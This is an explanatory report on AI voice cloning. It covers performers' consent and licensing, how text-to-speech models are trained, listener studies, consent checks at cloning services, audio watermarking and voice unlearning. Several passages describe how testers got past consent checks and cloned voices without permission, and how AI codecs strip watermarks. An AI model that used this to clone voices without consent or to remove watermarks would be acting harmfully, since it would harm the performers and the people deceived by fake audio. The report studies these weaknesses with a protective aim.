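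Some performers don't get the chance to refuse. In early 2023, SAG-AFTRA members complained about a clause in the terms of the audiobook distributor Findaway Voices. According to Writer Beware's *Findaway Voices, Machine Learning, and the New Rights Frontier*, the clause let Apple use audiobooks for machine learning unless the author or licence holder opted out, so a narrator who objected would have needed one of them to do it for her.

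A company can also make refusal part of its business. A British voiceover company that has operated since 1998 says on its page *AI and Ethics* that it uses only human artists and doesn't recommend AI voices for professional client work. It finds them slow to refine, often short of nuance, legally uncertain and possibly bad for a brand. The company has a commercial interest in this view because it sells human performance. Its complaint about quality is also in tension with the economic case for refusal, since poor synthetic voices would threaten few jobs. As the voices improve, the complaint about quality weakens and the argument from lost work grows stronger.

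Even this company accepts properly licensed TTS for accessibility, for people who can't use their own voices for medical or other reasons, for internal material and for guide tracks, the temporary recordings that editors use during production. Allowing it for guide tracks is a bigger concession than it sounds, because the agency owner Lisa Ristau saw this kind of paid work going to AI.

### Where the positions differ

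| | Recordings behind the base model | Who approves each use | How permission ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moody Pines | Licensed from performers, by its own account | The artist, on the planned marketplace | No public rule |
| Voice Library | Public, third-party and users' material | Nobody; the artist agrees once, when sharing the voice | At once, or after three months to two years |
| Iconic Marketplace | ElevenLabs' models, as in the Voice Library | The rights holder | As each licence provides |
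| Developers who train on public speech | Largely public recordings | Usually nobody asks the speaker | The speaker gave none to withdraw |
| Performers who refuse | None of theirs, if they can prevent it | They refuse every use | They never give it |

Moody Pines and ElevenLabs differ most over how the base model is trained. ElevenLabs trains its models on "publicly available or third-party information" where the law permits, and on material that users supply, according to its *Privacy Policy* (2026), updated in November. Business customers on Enterprise plans are exempt by default, while everyone else has to switch off a setting to opt out. ElevenLabs also says it doesn't use people's data to clone their voices without consent. Consent to cloning is separate from consent to training, so a licensed clone can still run on a model trained on data from people who weren't asked for permission.

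Her permission to train is also harder to take back than her clone. Outside Europe, ElevenLabs' *Terms of Service (non-EEA)* (2026) give the company a "perpetual and irrevocable" licence to use her recordings and voice model to improve its services and develop new ones. She can opt out of future training, but that doesn't undo what the company has already done with her recordings and voice model. ElevenLabs' *Terms of Service (EEA)* (2024), which may have been replaced, limited the licence to the duration set out in its contracts. On those terms, an actor in Los Angeles gives up more than one in Warsaw for the same service. Moody Pines works with artists in both cities and could offer them the same terms.

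Moody Pines promises to let ordinary artists approve uses of their voices, as ElevenLabs lets celebrities do. That would be a real improvement for an actor who fears her voice will be used to advertise payday loans, provided that customers are willing to wait for her answer. It does not help colleagues who lose work to her clone. Both companies treat a licence as a matter between the artist and the customer, so a performer who refuses on her colleagues' behalf would object to both.

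ElevenLabs currently offers clearer terms for ending permission. An actor who sets no notice period can withdraw her clone from every customer at once, which Ethovox's talent agreement doesn't allow. Podsiadło didn't tell XYZ what happens when an artist accepts a proposal and later regrets it. Until Moody Pines publishes a rule, an actor whose main concern is being able to withdraw her clone quickly may be better off in the Voice Library, as long as she turns down the extra pay for a longer notice period.

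## Can a good voice be built from a few licensed recordings?

An actor gains little from controlling a clone that sounds too poor for anyone to license. S20 backed Moody Pines partly because it hoped the company could make accurate, emotionally convincing clones from relatively few recordings, though Gola did not tell XYZ how many hours that would take. Four hours of one actor would have been very little in 2017, but it is a lot in 2026, when some systems can imitate a new voice from less than a minute of speech. Those systems were first trained on thousands of hours of other people's recordings, however, and a company that promises licensed voices has to account for those recordings too.

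### How a sentence becomes a voice

A TTS system usually starts by rewriting the text into the words a person would say, so that "$12.50" becomes "twelve dollars and fifty cents". Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026), in *Alania-2*, tested their Turkish system with and without this step on 96 sentences containing digits. With it, the system spoke all the critical details, such as amounts and dates, correctly in 86 of them. Without it, the system did so in none, but the model had been trained only on rewritten text, so other systems may cope better.

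The software then splits the words into letters, speech sounds or fragments of words. In a common current design, a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) reads these and produces a string of audio codes, each a number that stands for a short slice of sound. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PilotTTS*, describe a system of this type from Amap, Alibaba's mapping business. The program that makes its codes, called a tokeniser, reduces each 40 milliseconds of sound to D numbers and rounds each one to a whole number between −K and K. The number of possible codes is then

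(2K + 1)^D = 6,561

and ten seconds of speech becomes a string of 250 codes. The language model picks them one at a time. If a₁ is the first code and a_N the last, the probability of the whole string is

P(a₁, …, a_N | text, speaker) = P(a₁ | text, speaker) × P(a₂ | text, speaker, a₁) × … × P(a_N | text, speaker, a₁, …, a_(N−1))

Each choice therefore depends on the text, the speaker and all the earlier codes, which helps keep a sentence's intonation coherent to the end.

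"Speaker" in this formula stands for a description that software extracts from a reference recording. In PilotTTS, the description includes a speaker embedding, which is a fixed list of numbers that sums up the sound of the voice, and a part that captures how the person talks, including speed and melody. During training, Li and colleagues always took the description from a different sentence than the one the model had to produce. The model therefore couldn't copy the target speech from the description and had to use whatever stays the same about a person from one sentence to the next.

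A second model turns the codes into a spectrogram, a chart of how strong each frequency is from moment to moment. It starts from random noise and refines it in ten steps, guided by the codes, the speaker embedding and the reference recording. A vocoder then converts the spectrogram into a waveform that a loudspeaker can play. In this kind of system, a person's delivery depends mainly on the language model, and the colour of the voice mainly on the second model. Other designs merge some of these steps. For example, Tacotron 2, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, predicted the spectrogram directly from letters.

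### Hours, minutes or seconds of one person

The most direct way to build a voice is to train a system from scratch on one speaker. The system then has to learn everything from that speaker's recordings, including how English spelling works and where people pause for breath. Tacotron 2 learned from 24.6 hours of one professional speaker, six times what the actor recorded in her few days in the studio.

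Fine-tuning needs much less audio. A developer takes a base model and continues its training on an artist's recordings, which adjusts the model towards her voice. *Collecting, Curating, and Annotating Good Quality Speech deepfake dataset for Famous Figures* (2025) describes fine-tuning two models on one to three hours of each person's speech. ElevenLabs has asked for at least 30 minutes for its Professional Voice Clone.

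Zero-shot cloning requires no further training. The developer gives a base model a short recording and some text, and the model reads the text in something like the recorded voice. An impostor can use the technique as easily as a licensed company can. The deepfake researchers found that their two fine-tuned models matched voices poorly this way, while newer models did much better.

Saygili and colleagues tried both instant cloning and fine-tuning on one system. For instant cloning, 20 to 30 seconds of reference audio worked best. The model skipped 21.9% of the words when it treated the reference as the beginning of a recording to continue, but 1.7% when it used the reference only as a description of the voice. They also trained a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra settings that leaves the base model unchanged. About two minutes of training made the clone clearly more like the speaker.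 An actor who supplies hours of audio can therefore still expect a better likeness than one who supplies seconds, if the company fine-tunes.

### Podsiadło's experiments with smaller corpora

The idea that S20 is paying for goes back at least to Podsiadło's time at Google. In *Experiments with Training Corpora for Statistical Text-to-speech Systems*, Podsiadło and Ungureanu (2018) studied how training recordings affect the quality of the voice. Some developers had begun to train on much larger and noisier collections, but the two researchers suspected that clean recordings with widely varied rhythm, stress and melody would help more. They also expected quality to stop improving after the first few hours of recordings.

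To test this, they defined the features they wanted in a corpus and engineered a dataset with an optimised distribution of them. A speaker reading ordinary prose may record thousands of statements but few questions, and the thousandth statement is of very little use for training a system. A designed script can cover the same variety in far less studio time. In listening tests, the smaller, engineered corpus gave the same speech quality as much larger datasets. The result was clearest for voices that used WaveNet, a neural network from Google DeepMind that generates a waveform one sample at a time.

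Around the same time, Vít, Hanzlíček and Matoušek studied a similar question in *On the Analysis of Training Data for WaveNet-based Speech Synthesis*. They trained WaveNet on about 14 hours of recordings from one professional Czech speaker, then on smaller subsets. Thirteen listeners rated 20 sentences from each version on a scale of 0 to 100, with the natural recordings included for comparison. The average score was 78 for the full corpus, 73 for three hours and 65 for 500 sentences, or roughly 40 minutes. It fell sharply to 41 with 200 sentences.

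This supports Podsiadło and Ungureanu quite well, although the eleven extra hours did raise the score slightly, by five points. Errors in the labels had a much larger effect. When Vít and colleagues replaced 5% of the speech sounds in the annotations with arbitrary wrong ones, the score fell from 81 to 48. A company may be better off with a few carefully checked hours of recordings than with many carelessly checked ones.

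However, the Czech test didn't cover acting, which matters a great deal to Moody Pines. Vít and colleagues imposed the original speaker's melody and timing on the synthetic sentences, so WaveNet didn't have to generate either. Three hours of recordings were nearly enough to reproduce the sound of a voice, but the test can't show whether they were enough to produce a performance in that voice.

Both studies also date from the WaveNet era. Systems have changed a lot since, so the "first few hours" in Podsiadło's hypothesis can't be applied directly to a 2026 model. Still, the finding is decent evidence that she knows how to get more from a small corpus, which is what S20 said it was buying.

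### Borrowing from six other speakers

Amazon researchers, who cited Podsiadło's paper, later asked whether other people's recordings could make up for a shortage of the target speaker's. *Effect of data reduction on seq-to-seq acoustic models for speech synthesis*, by Latorre, Lachowicz and colleagues, used recordings from seven speakers. The model that used the least data was trained on 1,250 sentences or phrases from the target speaker and 5,000 from each of the other six. Listeners found its speech more natural than that of an older unit selection system with over ten times as many recordings of the target speaker.

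Mixing speakers also made the systems much more reliable. Models of this type sometimes lost their place in a sentence and skipped or repeated parts of it. A single-speaker model trained on 8,500 utterances read 35% of the test sentences correctly, and one trained on 25,000 read 69% correctly. The economical mixture read 91% correctly.

The clones still sounded less natural than real speech. In the main comparisons, median naturalness scores were between 71 and 77 for recordings and between 62 and 67 for models trained on at least 5,000 utterances from each of the seven speakers. A single-speaker model trained on 25,000 utterances was slightly better than the mixtures, so enough recordings from one person could produce a better voice than a mixture.

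It is less clear how much likeness the economical version lost. Listeners gave it 71 out of 100 for sounding like the right person, against 73 for the better mixtures and 76 for real recordings. Latorre and colleagues conclude that similarity suffers, but across all speakers only the real recordings differed significantly from the rest. They also suggest that mixing speakers may make the delivery more generic, and that listeners may like this. An audiobook publisher might like it too, but an actor known for an unusual way of finishing sentences has more reason to worry.

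### What thousands of hours add

Later work moved from tens of hours of training speech to hundreds of thousands. Du, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of the same model in *CosyVoice 3*, which describes a system from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab. One version was trained on 3,000 hours and the other on 170,000. They had each version clone unfamiliar voices from short samples. They used a speech recogniser to count wrong words and other software to score how closely each clone matched its sample, with 1 as a perfect match.

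| Training audio | Wrong words in English | Similarity to the English sample |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 hours | 6.60% | 0.614 |
| 170,000 hours | 2.46% | 0.747 |
| 1 million hours | 2.02% | 0.790 |
| Real recordings of the same people | 2.14% | 0.742 |

The first increase, to 57 times as much audio, removed almost two thirds of the errors. The second removed less than a fifth of the remaining errors, and Du and colleagues describe a plateau. The million-hour version also covered more languages and kinds of text, so its improvement didn't come from volume alone.

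In the last row, the best clones score as more similar to the sample than the speaker's own other recordings do. A person's voice varies with mood, health and microphone, while a clone can stick closely to the one sample it received. A score of 0.790 therefore doesn't show that the clone represents her voice better than her own recordings do.

The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because models trained on less have caught up. Li and colleagues trained PilotTTS on 200,000 hours of public audio, and it got 1.50% of words wrong on the same English test, close to the 1.45% for the best version of CosyVoice 3. They cleaned noisy clips, compared transcripts from several speech recognisers, and threw out recordings with clipped sentences, overlapping speakers or signs of synthetic speech. *Time-Layer Adaptive Alignment for Speaker Similarity in Flow-Matching Based Zero-Shot TTS* (2025)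 describes a better training method that let one model match the speaker similarity of another trained on four times as much data.

This is Podsiadło's old argument for careful selection, applied on an enormous scale. Two hundred thousand hours is about 50,000 times what the actor recorded. The tests also involve imitating a stranger immediately, which is difficult, so they probably overstate what a company needs to reproduce only the performers in its own catalogue.

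### Can a clone be sad about a parcel?

Gola's description of the bet includes emotion as well as likeness, and the published results for emotion are weaker. Du and colleagues had several systems clone happy, sad and angry samples, using new text that sometimes matched the sample's emotion and sometimes was unrelated to it. Software then classified the emotion in the cloned speech.

The larger CosyVoice 3 model produced recognisable sadness 64% of the time when the text was sad, but only 44% when it wasn't. For anger, the figure fell from 72% to 48%. Much of the emotion in the systems' speech came from the words rather than the performance in the sample. An actor can make a neutral line like "your parcel will arrive on Tuesday" sound sad, but a clone that relies on the text for emotion will probably read it neutrally.

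Du and colleagues got better results by rewarding the model when recognition software detected the right emotion. On unrelated text, accuracy rose to 98% for happiness and 68% for anger, but reached only 50% for sadness. The method could also make pronunciation worse. Because software supplied both the rewards and the scores, human listeners might find the emotions less convincing than the figures suggest.

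Developers usually train voice models to express emotion using recordings labeled by emotion. PilotTTS used about 2,200 hours of these, plus 200 hours for laughter, breathing, crying and coughing. More than half of the 2,200 hours were augmented versions rather than high-quality recordings. CosyVoice 3 used 5,000 hours of speech paired with instructions about emotion, speed, accent or role. No single actor could record that much, so the base model has to learn most of this expression from other people's recordings.

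Fine-tuning can then transfer those skills from the base model to a clone. Du and colleagues mixed a target speaker's recordings with their general collection of speaking styles during fine-tuning, and labelled the speaker and style. The resulting voice could follow instructions to speak in styles the target had not recorded. This is useful for a customer who needs an angry line from an actor who recorded only calm ones. Podsiadło wants a synthetic voice to be "the voice of a human". A contract can give the actor rights over her synthetic voice, but the anger in that line still comes from other people's acting.

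Licensed recordings could have an advantage in emotional range. A company that pays an actor can ask her to read the same sentence happily, sadly and angrily, so it knows which emotion each recording is meant to express. Someone who collects podcasts has to guess the emotion and will seldom find the same words spoken in three moods. A few hours of these acted recordings might improve a clone's range more than many hours of ordinary narration. Moody Pines hasn't published a test of this idea. Its competitor ElevenLabs already demonstrated emotional expression, whispering and singing when it presented its v4 model in June 2026, according to XYZ.

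### Whether listeners can tell

Software scores only approximate listeners' judgments, but two studies have asked listeners directly. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) tested clones of 40 speakers, made with ElevenLabs' instant cloning tool from about four minutes of each person reading sentences. Fifty British listeners heard one sentence from each real voice and one from each clone. They judged the clones to be human 58% of the time and the real voices 62% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. In a second experiment, the figures were 70% for the clones and 72% for the real voices.

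The same study offers some unexpected support for Podsiadło's preference for voices with a person behind them. It also tested voices created with ElevenLabs' software from a description of sex, age and accent, and listeners took these for human only about 40% of the time. Clones of real people were far more convincing, at least with the tools of October 2024, when the researchers ran the tests. But the clones and the other voices were made with different tools, so the comparison doesn't prove that basing a voice on a real person made the difference.

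In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested likeness as well as realism. They cloned the voices of 220 people from two short recordings each, again with ElevenLabs. Listeners who heard a real clip followed by a clone of the same person judged them to be the same speaker about 80% of the time. When the two clips came from different people with similar voices, the typical listener judged them to be the same speaker 11% of the time. Other listeners, who judged single clips, recognised 61% of the clones as AI and 67% of the real voices as real.

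So a few minutes of recordings can produce a clone that strangers accept in short, neutral sentences. The test conditions somewhat favored the clones. Lavan and colleagues removed background noise and breaths from every recording, including the human ones, and regenerated clones with obvious faults. Barrington and colleagues used clips that averaged five seconds, and found that listeners judged longer clips and unscripted ones more accurately. A novel takes about ten hours to read aloud, and a listener who would accept one sentence may notice after a few chapters that every paragraph ends the same way.

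The listeners also didn't know the speakers, so they couldn't tell whether a clone had lost an actor's particular laugh, though her regular clients might. Both studies used ElevenLabs, which trains its models partly on publicly available material, so neither can show how good a clone would sound on a base model trained only on licensed speech.

### The recordings behind the small sample

| Source of the voice | Recordings of the target | Recordings of other people |
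|---|---|---|
| Tacotron 2 | 24.6 hours | None |
| Latorre and colleagues | 1,250 utterances | 30,000 utterances from six speakers, plus a vocoder trained on about 75 speakers |
| Saygili and colleagues | 20 to 30 seconds | 1,772 hours, plus 16,423 hours of synthetic speech |
| Li and colleagues | A short sample | 200,000 hours, plus a borrowed tokeniser |
| Du and colleagues | A short sample | 1 million hours, with a tokeniser trained on about 530,000 |

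A clone now needs less audio from one person because the base model has already been trained on recordings of other people. *Unseen Speaker and Language Adaptation for Lightweight Text-To-Speech with Adapters* (2025) tested this dependence fairly directly. A base model trained on one Spanish speaker adapted less well to a new voice than one trained on several. A model apparently needs examples of how voices differ before it can quickly learn what is distinctive about one of them. SAG-AFTRA similarly said, in announcing the Ethovox deal, that a base model "requires volumes of underlying voice data" for replicas to work properly.

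This is the central difficulty for Moody Pines, because the actor's consent covers only her own four hours. CosyVoice 3 learned mainly from internet audiobooks, videos and podcasts in languages other than Chinese and English, the kind of material Podsiadło rejects. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating TTS, notes that consent and licence terms are often unclear for the large speech collections used to train modern systems. Some developers write only that they used "in-house data". The paper proposes that evaluators also check whether a system's developers had permission to train on the voices.

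Even if a company licensed every hour of its own training corpus, it could still bring in unlicensed speech through a free component. PilotTTS's 200,000-hour training corpus doesn't include the recordings used to train its tokeniser, which Li and colleagues took ready-made from CosyVoice 3. Du and colleagues had built that tokeniser from part of another model, MinMo, which was trained on more than 1.4 million hours of speech. Even their 3,000-hour experiment relied on the tokeniser.

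Synthetic training data can make the original recordings even harder to trace. VoxCPM2, a larger model that reads text in 30 languages, generated 90 per cent of the speech used to train Alania-2, so no performer had to record those 16,423 hours. Alania-2's two built-in voices don't belong to real people either. But a larger model learns from recordings of its own, so a small model with all its licences in order may still depend on speech that somebody else scraped.

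It is debatable which components' training data a promise of consent should cover. A vocoder or tokeniser helps produce the sound customers hear, so any serious promise seems to cover its training data. A speech recogniser that only checks transcripts has a weaker connection to the finished voice, and few actors would object to it as strongly. NAVA's pledge requires signatories to build their base models on voices they sourced themselves, but a company could interpret "base model" to include or exclude the tokeniser.

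### Models trained only on licensed speech

Developers can train text-to-speech models on recordings with clearer permission. *OpenBibleTTS* (2026) offers models for languages with little recorded speech, trained on scripture recordings whose Creative Commons licence allows reuse. *BanglaKontho* (2026) goes further on consent, since both the rights holder and the narrator agreed to the release of its 20 hours of Bangla audiobook narration. Its licence doesn't allow commercial use, however, and its developers recommend adding other recordings for conversation because the narrator sounds like someone reading a book aloud.

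Other models use a mix of unrestricted and restricted recordings. *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on public-domain audiobooks and on Emilia, a collection of online audio licensed only for non-commercial research. Such a model is of little use to a company that wants to sell voices.

*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) reports more than 470,000 hours of openly licensed speech on YouTube, much more than PilotTTS needed. The researchers used it only for transcripts, and they had to choose over 2,000 channels by hand because so many people put open licences on videos that aren't theirs. Moody Pines says it avoids open audio libraries, so it has ruled out this supply.

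Some companies already claim to sell what Moody Pines promises. CereProc states that it licensed all its voice training data from legitimate sources and from actors under contract. Voice123, a marketplace for voice actors, says it trained its AI model on "open-source licensed data", not on the audio its members upload. Both are the companies' own accounts, but CereProc's comes closer to showing that the speakers consented, since someone other than the speaker may have granted an open licence. Ethovox set out to build a fully consented base model but hasn't announced a finished one.

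Nobody appears to have published a listening test that compares a large base model built only on performers' licensed recordings with a leading model, so it is unknown how much quality a company gives up for full consent. The loss could be small if careful scripts and good labels make up for having less data, or it could be large enough to keep a clone from getting work.

### What Moody Pines could build

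Moody Pines hasn't said which base model it uses or how many hours it records per voice. It has several dozen voices. If that means 50 performers with four hours of recordings each, the company has about 200 hours, a fifteenth of the smallest corpus Du and colleagues tried.

Moody Pines could fine-tune another developer's base model. Judging by ElevenLabs' tools, it would then have a good chance of producing natural clones, even from much less than four hours of recordings. But the clones would still rely on any unlicensed speech used to train the base model.

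Building its own base model would cost more. Recording 3,000 hours would take 750 actors at four hours each, and their session fees at the Ethovox rates would total about $3.3 million. That is far more than the €500,000 at the top of S20's usual range. A company that raises a larger round later could conceivably pay it, though the 170,000 hours that made CosyVoice 3 so much better would still be out of reach.

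Moody Pines could train one model on all the performers in its catalogue and use it only to reproduce them, as Latorre and colleagues did with seven speakers. This more modest plan fits the company better, because it doesn't need to imitate strangers from half a minute of audio. Two hundred hours of clean, varied and well-labelled speech would be a respectable corpus for such a model, and in 2018 Podsiadło was researching how to design this kind of corpus. The vocoder would also need licensed recordings, but about 75 speakers were enough for Amazon's vocoder.

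A model like this would probably read news copy or driving directions well. Long novels, heavy emotion and languages the performers didn't record would be much harder, because it couldn't get those skills from a huge base model. Podsiadło's plan for specialised models makes sense under these limits, since a car's navigation voice doesn't need to express strong emotion. But S20 expects more accurate emotion as well as fewer recordings, and if every recording also has to be licensed, the published evidence gives much less support for the improvement in emotion.

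## Can an artist keep control once a voice has been cloned?

A voice licence binds only the people who sign it, and the actor still needs a way to detect breaches and stop them. Her chances of doing so depend on who holds a copy of her voice and in what form. Her four hours of recordings start as audio files in a studio. A company can turn them into a clone on its servers, a customer can publish speech from the clone, and an AI laboratory can buy the recordings as part of a corpus. Strangers can also imitate her without using those files.

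### Who can turn a recording into a clone

Anyone with a copy of the recordings can try to make a clone. Some models need only a three-second sample, as Kim, Kim and colleagues point out in *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025). The artist's best protection at this stage is that very few people have the recordings. A contract can name those people, require secure storage and set a date for deletion, but she can't easily check that every copy is gone. The Ethovox agreement requires the company to take "commercially reasonable steps" to secure its base model and related materials, according to SAG-AFTRA (2024). After a leak, lawyers could argue over whether the company had met that standard, but this wouldn't get the recordings back.

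A cloning service can also check that the person uploading recordings is the speaker in them. ElevenLabs' *Einführung von Voice Actor Payouts* describes a test for Professional Voice Clones called Voice Captcha, in which the user must read a text prompt aloud within a set time, in a voice that matches the training recordings. Someone who has only collected an actor's old audiobooks should find this much harder to pass than a form.

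Many voice-cloning products have required little proof of consent. In 2025 Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests products, tested cloning tools from six companies using existing audio of one of its employees. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo required only a ticked box or a similar declaration that the user had the right to clone the voice, IT Brew (2025) reports. Resemble AI required a live recording, and Descript a spoken consent statement. The testers easily got around Resemble AI's check, so NBC Miami counts five of the six products as having safeguards that are easy to bypass. Descript's was better but not foolproof. A custom clone cost $5 at ElevenLabs and $1 at Resemble AI, and was free at the other four.

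Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concludes that four of the six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. It recommends a technical way to confirm the speaker's consent. The test used one person's voice, so it shows that a stranger could make such a clone but doesn't measure how often this happens.

ElevenLabs is both an example of a strict check and one of the four, probably because it sells two kinds of clone. The Captcha applies to the Professional clones that owners can rent out, while its instant tool works from a short sample. When ElevenLabs responded to the findings, it named the Captcha and customer screening among its safeguards, according to Biometric Update. But a strict check on the marketplace mainly stops people from selling a stolen voice there, and an impostor who only wants to use one has no reason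 to list it.

More than a year later, at least one of the six, Speechify, was still drawing complaints. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, asked American regulators to investigate the company. The group's *Draft Complaint* (2026), prepared by law students at UCLA, says that Speechify now shows users a script to read as well as a box to tick. It alleges that neither step establishes whether the person whose voice is being cloned agreed. The students had cloned the voices of a private individual and a public figure who hadn't licensed their voice. The complaint gives only one side of the dispute.

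Moody Pines can verify performers' identities more easily because it records them directly and can see who is at the microphone. It will need a proper identity check if its planned marketplace accepts recordings made elsewhere.

### A clone that stays on the company's servers

A company can give the customer the cloned voice model, which the customer can then copy and run in private. Or it can host the model on its own servers, so that the customer sends in text and receives audio. This choice probably matters more to the actor than most of the wording in her licence, because the company can refuse requests only if they have to go through its servers.

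Hosting a cloned voice makes it possible to get the artist's approval before anyone generates speech. SAG-AFTRA told its members that its deal with the marketplace Narrativ gives performers oversight of every use of their replica in a commercial. The brand's offer must identify the product or service, so an actor can turn down an offer to advertise payday loans, though she still relies on the brand to describe the job honestly.

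The company can also log which customer generated which text, when, and under which licence. This lets it calculate the artist's pay and check each script against the uses she allowed. How much the log helps her depends on who can read it. If she sees only a monthly total of 400,000 characters, she can't tell whether they included a political advertisement. Customers might reasonably object to her reading their unreleased scripts, in which case an independent auditor could check a sample for her.

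If someone misuses a cloned voice, the host can close the customer's account. *Biden audio deepfake spurs AI startup ElevenLabs ... to ban account* (Murphy, Metz and Bergen, 2024) describes the best-known case. A synthetic Joe Biden voice urged people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary, and ElevenLabs banned the account used to make the audio. The ban could keep that customer from making another recording through the same account, but robocalls had already played the first one to voters.

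Hosting therefore does give the actor control over her cloned voice, but the company exercises it on her behalf. She depends on its staff to read the logs, on its security to keep the model from leaking, and on its staying in business, although a transfer clause can protect her if the company is sold. The log also doesn't record what happens after a customer downloads the audio. It can show that the customer generated a cheerful sentence about car insurance, but not that the customer later used it in an advertisement for something else.

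### Marking the audio that customers take away

Some companies try to keep track of finished audio with a watermark, an inaudible signal that software can later find. In many recent designs, developers train two neural networks together, one to add the signal to speech and the other to detect it. During training, the developers add noise to the marked audio or compress it before it reaches the second network, so that the first learns to put the signal where it will survive.

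The simplest watermarks only show that a system generated the clip, but others carry a code. WavMark, for example, uses 32 bits, which allows about 4.3 billion different codes. A company could give every licence its own code and use it to work out which customer's recording had leaked.

Juvela (2026), in *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, tested how well speech watermarks survive processing, using 1,000 clips of read speech, each up to ten seconds long. Juvela compared two existing systems, WavMark and AudioSeal, with a new watermark trained to withstand AI-based codecs (programs that compress audio and rebuild it). Juvela set the detectors to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked clips, then counted how many marked clips they found after various kinds of processing.

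| Processing | AudioSeal | WavMark | Juvela's watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 96.8% |
| Ordinary MP3 compression | 100% | 100% | 96.9% |
| Four of the AI-based codecs | 0.9% to 2.2% | 0.2% to 2.2% | 62.6% to 83.6% |

Since the detectors flag 1% of clips with no watermark, scores of around 1% or 2% mean that the two existing watermarks were almost entirely lost. Juvela's survived much more often. It was trained on two of the four codecs, but it was still detected in 63% and 77% of clips processed with the other two. In a listening test with 26 participants, the watermarked speech sounded about as good as the original. But the new watermark was less robust to room echo than the older ones, and it was often lost when clips went through several codecs.

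The older marks failed because a watermark has to sit in details that people don't hear, and an AI-based codec can discard those details when it compresses speech heavily and then rebuilds it. Juvela suggests that training against such codecs pushes the watermark into more essential parts of the signal. These codecs also have legitimate uses, such as sending speech over a poor connection, so a mark could disappear without anyone trying to remove it.

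A broader study gives little reason to expect that another watermark has solved the problem. Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, rebuilt nine watermarking schemes and tested them on three collections of speech and music. They applied 22 kinds of distortion in 109 configurations, including playback through real equipment and processing by generative AI. None of the schemes withstood every distortion. Wen and colleagues add that a company can't patch a watermark after deployment. Recordings already released keep the old watermark even if the company uses a better one in new audio.

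Somebody also has to check for the watermark. Suppose a video site scans a million clips, 100 of which contain the actor's cloned voice. At Juvela's setting, the detector would wrongly flag about 10,000 clips and correctly flag 100 at best. The site could choose a stricter setting, which would miss more damaged watermarks, or require a code that matches a real licence. A watermark is useful evidence against a customer who publishes the file unaltered, but it won't do much against a determined thief, and a clip without one could still be synthetic.

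Detection software that needs no watermark looks for signs of synthesis in the sound itself, but NBC Miami reports that it often struggles to tell real voices from synthetic ones. If an actor has licensed some synthetic speech, even a perfect detector would not show whether a particular clip was licensed. A voiceprint, a numerical description that software can use to recognise a speaker, would help her more. Software could search for her voice and compare any match with the company's log of permitted uses. This would require access to both the log and the sites where people publish audio, and at present a working actor seldom has either.

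### After a laboratory has trained on her recordings

Selling a corpus means handing over copies. The casting site Voices, for example, offers a collection of character voices with 35 emotions and more than 450 character types. According to Speech Technology's *Voices Launches Character Audio Dataset for Voice AI Training*, the files arrive transcribed, labelled and ready to use. A laboratory that buys them can train on them without sending further requests to a server the seller controls, so the seller can't block the training by refusing a request.

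If the actor changes her mind, the laboratory can delete her files, but it can't simply remove her four hours of recordings from a model it has already trained. During training, each recording slightly adjusts a huge number of settings that all the speakers share, so no separate part of the model contains hers.

Researchers have looked for ways to make a trained model forget, a process they call machine unlearning. The experiment most relevant to an actor is by Kim and colleagues, who trained a model on 50,000 hours of English speech and picked ten speakers, each with about 20 minutes of audio, for it to forget. They then gave the model short samples of those speakers and used software to score how closely it imitated them.

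Training a new model without the ten speakers barely reduced its ability to copy them. The average similarity score fell only from 0.708 to 0.687, because a model trained on thousands of other people can imitate a voice that was not in its training data. Even if an actor persuaded a laboratory to delete every recording of her and start again at enormous expense, the new model could still copy her from a short sample.

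Kim and colleagues did much better by teaching the model what to do instead. When the original model receives text but no voice sample, it reads the text in a random voice. They used these random voices as the correct answer whenever the input was a sample of a forgotten speaker, and continued to train the model normally on everyone else. They combined the two tasks as follows:

total error = 0.2 × error on other speakers + 0.8 × error on forgotten speakers

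Similarity to the forgotten speakers dropped to 0.169, about what the software gives two recordings of different people. For other speakers, similarity barely changed, from 0.649 to 0.631, and the model got 2.5% of words wrong instead of 2.1%. Human listeners' average rating for likeness to the forgotten speakers also fell, from 4.44 to 1.28. The voices are random because somebody could reverse the change if the model always disguised her in the same way, for instance by raising the pitch. One of the older unlearning methods also removed the likeness, but it left the model getting 47% of the words wrong for the forgotten speakers.

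The method also worked for a speaker whose recordings had never been in the training data, with similarity falling from 0.678 to 0.186. This is encouraging for actors who want to block imitations, but the method only stops the model from copying a particular voice. It isn't designed to remove whatever the model learned from an actor's recordings about asking a question or delivering a joke. An actor who regrets selling her recordings for training may care more about those lessons, since the laboratory's model might never have imitated her.

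Removing voices also poses practical problems. Kim and colleagues removed at most ten people's voices at once, a tiny fraction of SAG-AFTRA's membership. They warn that protecting one person could restrict others with similar voices, and that a company must be able to prove the voice is gone. The laboratory also needs recordings of the person whose voice it is removing.

Lee, Shin and Lee (2026), in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, propose a method that needs no retraining. While the model generates speech, their system suppresses the internal signals that carry a protected speaker's identity and preserves features such as emotion and rhythm. It worked for speakers both in and outside the training data, so a service could add new names to its list of protected speakers. But the original model remains intact, so the method protects the actor only where the operator keeps it switched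 on.

Wen and colleagues also describe how owners could watermark their recordings before releasing them. If a developer trains on the recordings, the model's speech may carry the mark too, and the owner can then show where the developer got its data. This would suit a corpus company that suspects a customer of breaking its licence. Given how the nine schemes performed, though, Moody Pines couldn't count on the mark surviving in the model's speech.

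### Imitations by people who signed nothing

A successful actor has years of games, interviews and showreels online. An impostor can clone her voice from those, and her contract with Moody Pines doesn't bind him. Consumer Reports tested much the same situation, using existing audio rather than a new recording made for cloning.

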